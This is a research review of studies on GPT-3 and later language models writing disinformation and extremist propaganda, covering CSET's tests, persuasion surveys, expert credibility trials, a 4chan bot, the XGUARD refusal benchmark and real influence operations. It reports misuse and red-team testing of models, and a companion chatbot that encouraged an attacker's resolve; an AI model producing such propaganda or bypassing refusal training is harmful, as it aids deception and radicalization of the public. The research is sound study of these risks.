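McGuffie and Newhouse had called for a survey of how believable and effective synthetic extremist text is. Disinformation researchers soon tested GPT-3's writing on readers, but they used political messages rather than extremist ones and mostly did not cite the CTEC study. Terrorism scholars did cite it, and their research came closer to the proposed survey.

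### CSET's tests of GPT-3

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined whether GPT-3 could write material for a disinformation campaign like the one Russia ran around the 2016 American election. Like the CTEC researchers, the CSET team had free access to GPT-3. They tested it on six tasks as half of a "human-machine team", in which a person writes the prompts and picks the best results.

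| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excels with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt, such as a headline | Performs well; consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
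| Seeding | New conspiracy narratives like QAnon's | Easily mimics the style; effect on followers unclear |
| Wedging | Messages to provoke or divide particular groups | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views on foreign policy | Changed some survey respondents' positions |

The seeding task most resembles the CTEC study, which had GPT-3 answer questions as a QAnon believer. According to Vice, the CSET researchers thought QAnon suited GPT-3 because QAnon messages are vague, sometimes nonsensical and full of falsehoods, which makes the model's lapses hard to notice. If they were right, CTEC's best-known example was one of the easier tests it could have chosen. For ethical reasons, CSET did not test its QAnon messages on the public.

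CSET studied persuasion in more depth than CTEC had. CSET surveyed about 1,700 people on whether the United States should withdraw troops from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). The percentage who opposed the sanctions doubled after respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected.

CSET's survey was a real advance on CTEC's work, but it reveals little about radicalization, since many respondents probably had no firm view on sanctions. The reported doubling is also hard to interpret without the starting percentage, which CSET leaves out of its summary. The summary does not mention the CTEC study, and CSET took its tasks from known disinformation campaigns rather than from research on radicalization. The two projects are similar mainly because both tested the same new model for misuse.

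### The dispute over the coverage

Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* called the combined output of a model and a skilled operator "nothing less than frightening", but also quoted CSET's caveat that no existing system could replace Russia's whole troll operation. Knight's (2021) Wired article, *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now*, reported on the same CSET study under a headline claiming that GPT-3 could "dupe human readers".

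The next day, The Next Web published *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021), which praised the research but objected to the coverage. It argued that GPT-3's full articles were nearly useless for deceiving people, that its tweets worked only after heavy human selection, and that a troll farm could produce lies more cheaply without it.

The objection had some basis. Infosecurity Magazine reported from a talk by two of the CSET researchers that GPT-3's rewritten news articles scored lower for authenticity than real ones. One of the researchers, Micah Musser, argued that the text might not need to be very good if someone could produce a lot of it. That is plausible, but CSET had shown its respondents only five messages.

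A better reply came from an experiment run that December. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested articles rather than tweets because language models tend to do worse on longer text. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new ones on each topic. They used few-shot prompting, as the CTEC study did, but do not cite that study. Each prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated topics and a sentence or two stating the point the new article should make.

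They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had not read an article on the topic, 43.5% among those who had read a GPT-3 article, and 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not make the intended point, and without those two the difference between the GPT-3 articles and the originals was no longer statistically significant.

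This is strong evidence against The Next Web's claims about articles and heavy selection. But the articles were short, at roughly 150 to 300 words, and respondents gave their opinions right after reading, so the effect may not have lasted. The originals were not especially good either, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. The experiment also could not show whether propagandists would find GPT-3 worth the effort.

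### A framework for influence operations

In October 2021, about 30 experts, including Alex Newhouse, met to discuss how language models would affect influence operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, drew on that meeting. Renée DiResta, who had used the CTEC study in *The Atlantic*, co-wrote the report, but its bibliography does not include the study. Newhouse may have brought the study's ideas to the workshop, but the report does not show which ideas came from him.

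Goldstein and colleagues organize their predictions under three headings that disinformation researchers already used:

- **Actors:** cheaper text could attract more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that run campaigns for hire.
- **Behavior:** campaigns could grow in scale and adopt new tactics, such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time.
- **Content:** messages could suit the target's language and culture better, and be harder to detect because no two need to be identical.

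CTEC's samples were evidence of what GPT-3 could write, but its idea of a forum full of invented users was still a prediction about behavior. The report also lists what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it. A better model helps only with the first. Andrew Lohn of CSET thought that the need for many social media accounts was a serious obstacle, and that platforms should look for the accounts because they had little hope of detecting the text.

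Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but less sure how propagandists would use them. They also left open when easy-to-use tools would reach the public, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months before their report came out.

### Testing extremist text on experts

Terrorism scholars discussed the CTEC study more directly. In 2022 Stéphane Baele, who studies extremist propaganda, wrote the guide *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* for CREST, a British center for research on security threats. He called the CTEC report a "much-needed first exploration" and wrote that no other work had seriously considered the risk of AI-generated extremist propaganda. He criticized it for not testing fine-tuning, which he thought necessary for truly credible text.

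The guide describes the study as commissioned by OpenAI and wrongly names the model as GPT-2. It also omits CTEC's earlier fine-tuning of GPT-2 itself, although its further reading includes *Release Strategies*, which contains the results. The gap Baele saw was therefore smaller than he suggested, although CTEC had not tested the GPT-2 output on outside readers either.

Baele and his colleagues generated thousands of texts in the styles of white supremacists, the Islamic State (ISIS) and incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. They borrowed the idea of a human-machine team from CSET. Much of the output was obvious junk. Most of the rest was credible only after someone who knew the group's jargon made small corrections, and longer texts needed more corrections.

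These results are hard to compare with CTEC's, which sound more impressive, because McGuffie and Newhouse printed a few samples without a failure rate, whereas Baele's team reported on a large body of output, including the failures. Baele concluded that nobody could mass-produce convincing extremist text with an unmodified model, but he expected fine-tuning to become easy soon.

His team then ran two survey experiments, one on paragraphs from ISIS magazines and one on incel forum posts. The participants were academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of that kind of language. They first judged whether each text came from the group in question, without knowing that a model had written some of them. The experts attributed the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS 87% of the time, one percentage point more than for the genuine paragraphs. In a second task, they knew that some texts were synthetic,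 but did only slightly better than chance and had little confidence in their answers.

The published version, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (2024), by Baele, Naserian and Katz, describes itself as the first rigorous evaluation of the question. It is much closer to the survey CTEC wanted than CSET's work was, and its experts, unlike CTEC's, did not know which texts were synthetic. But the CREST guide does not specify whether the researchers removed the junk before sampling. If they did, the 87% applies to selected text rather than to everything the model wrote.

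The survey also covers only half of CTEC's request, because it tested whether the text was believable but not whether it was effective. It also showed single passages to scholars rather than whole conversations to people who use such forums. Regular members might notice that a newcomer doesn't know about last week's argument, which a single passage wouldn't reveal.

According to Baele's handbook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Miron Lakomy's *Artificial Intelligence as a Terrorism Enabler?* (2023) extended the warning beyond propaganda to practical knowledge, such as help with bombs or cyberattacks. VentureBeat had wrongly attributed this danger to GPT-3's manifestos in 2020. Baele credits CTEC with a "first demonstration" that a large language model could easily generate extremist content, and repeats the claim that OpenAI commissioned the study.

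CTEC returned to the subject in a research note by Jackson and Berger, written in late 2023 or after, which does not mention the 2020 study. Jackson and Berger dismiss GPT-3 as obsolete and describe leading models as statistics engines that produce plausible text "without actually understanding their meaning". This agrees with Emily Bender's position in the dispute over "knowledge".

Jackson and Berger also shared Bender's interest in training data, and argued that extremist and conspiracy sites were overrepresented in it, partly because the people who write for them write so much. They expected AI-made hoaxes to increase sharply, but thought that some fears about generative AI, and the hopes for it, might be overblown.

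### Copycat models

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI developer and YouTuber, fine-tuned a model on three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, then used it to publish more than 30,000 new posts there. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the model was one that anyone could download, which makes it an early example of the copycat models that CTEC had feared. Baele, however, identifies the model as GPT-3.

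Kilcher's stunt is the closest thing to a test of CTEC's synthetic forum. Users took a long time to work out why their board had become so busy, and they kept talking to the bot in the meantime. But Kilcher was not recruiting for anyone, and the people he fooled had already chosen to spend time on a board full of racist posts. The episode is good evidence that synthetic posts can pass as human on such a board, but it does not show whether they draw new people in or push anyone toward violence.

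*XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor, with 3,840 prompts on propaganda, recruitment, tactical instruction and attack planning. Llama 3 produced extremist content in response to 3% of the prompts, and Gemma in response to 97%. The other four models ranged from 58% to 83%.

The 97% figure needs careful interpretation because Abishethvarman and colleagues graded output on a scale from refusal to operational help for attacks, and much of Gemma's output fell in the middle. Some of it expressed sympathy for extremist views, which they classify as free expression rather than explicit propaganda. They did not assess whether the text would convince anyone in a real extremist community, so their figures mostly reflect how often a model refuses.

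The gap between Llama 3 and the other models is still informative because CTEC had imagined copycats as models with no safeguards, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse before releasing it. This training protects more against casual misuse than against determined people with technical skills, who can remove it. *XGUARD* does not cite the CTEC study.

### Use by influence operators

The clearest case of an influence operation adopting a language model is DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, it copied stories from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using AI to rewrite them with a chosen slant, which its operators revealed when they accidentally published parts of their instructions to the model. A notice in one article named GPT-3 as the model, though such a label may not identify the exact version.

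Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analyzed 22,889 articles from the website DC Weekly. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. AI may not account for the whole increase, because other things may have changed at the site at the same time. The researchers also showed 880 Americans stories about Ukraine from before and after the change, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the stories were or how credible readers found the site.

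The case also bears on The Next Web's argument about cost. Copying stories was already about the cheapest way to produce propaganda, yet the operators found a model worth using, probably because it let them draw on mainstream sources and change the slant. Wack and colleagues do not cite the 2020 CTEC study, but they cite *Release Strategies*, which includes CTEC's earlier work.

Operators now use AI for more than writing posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media content, produce code for automating logins, format data for worksheets and polish reports on their own work. Also in June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of banned accounts that probably came from China. In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*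 (2026) that it had banned Russian accounts for promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. A rule against generating propaganda is easier to apply to the first kind of request than to the second, which can look like ordinary office work.

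Widespread use of generative AI has not brought the large effects many people predicted. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. One reason they give is that persuading large numbers of people is hard. This is consistent with the survey experiments, because everyone in them had to read the text. Outside a survey, a propagandist must first get people's attention, and most of those people will also hear the other side.

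### Use by extremists

Some extremists wanted to use the technology as CTEC had predicted. Inkstick reported that in early 2023 Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab and a promoter of white supremacist ideas, urged Christian nationalists to build their own AI and use it to win over the next generation. He liked that it could make content quickly and at very low cost, the advantage McGuffie and Newhouse had pointed out.

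Extremists later used AI mostly for media other than text. Baele's chapter lists fake neo-Nazi images on Telegram, al-Qaeda posters, synthetic jihadist songs and Islamic State supporters who used AI to transcribe and translate speeches. After the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, an Islamic State supporter used AI to make a video from the group's official statements. In Context's *Pro-Islamic State AI-generated video follows Moscow attack*, Federico Borgonovo, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, called the video "quite good for an AI product" but average as propaganda.

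The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) uses the term "Slop Jihad" for low-quality, partly AI-made content that young people spread on TikTok. One prominent subject is Zahran Hashim, who helped carry out the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. AI videos show him as a DJ and a football fan. These videos are obviously not the work of a serious movement, so they don't fit CTEC's idea that synthetic content would radicalize people by seeming authentic. They may still make Hashim seem familiar and likeable.

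Baele has fewer examples of text, mainly from 4chan, where users turned Meta's Llama model into an anti-Semitic chatbot and talked to a racist version of ChatGPT. He counts both as the kind of use that McGuffie and Newhouse foresaw, but calls extremists' overall use of generative AI "sporadic and disjointed". Private forums are hard to observe, so researchers could have missed some synthetic posts. Extremists also have reason to hold back, since followers who expect a cleric or commander to write his own words may lose respect for him if he uses AI.

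Unlike users of CTEC's forum, the chatbots' users knew they were talking to a machine. Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II on Christmas Day 2021, knew this too. According to Baele, Chail's intense conversations with a companion on the chatbot app Replika played a part in his resolve. Chail found the kind of company in one chatbot that CTEC thought a synthetic forum could offer, though no extremist group had built the chatbot or needed to disguise it.
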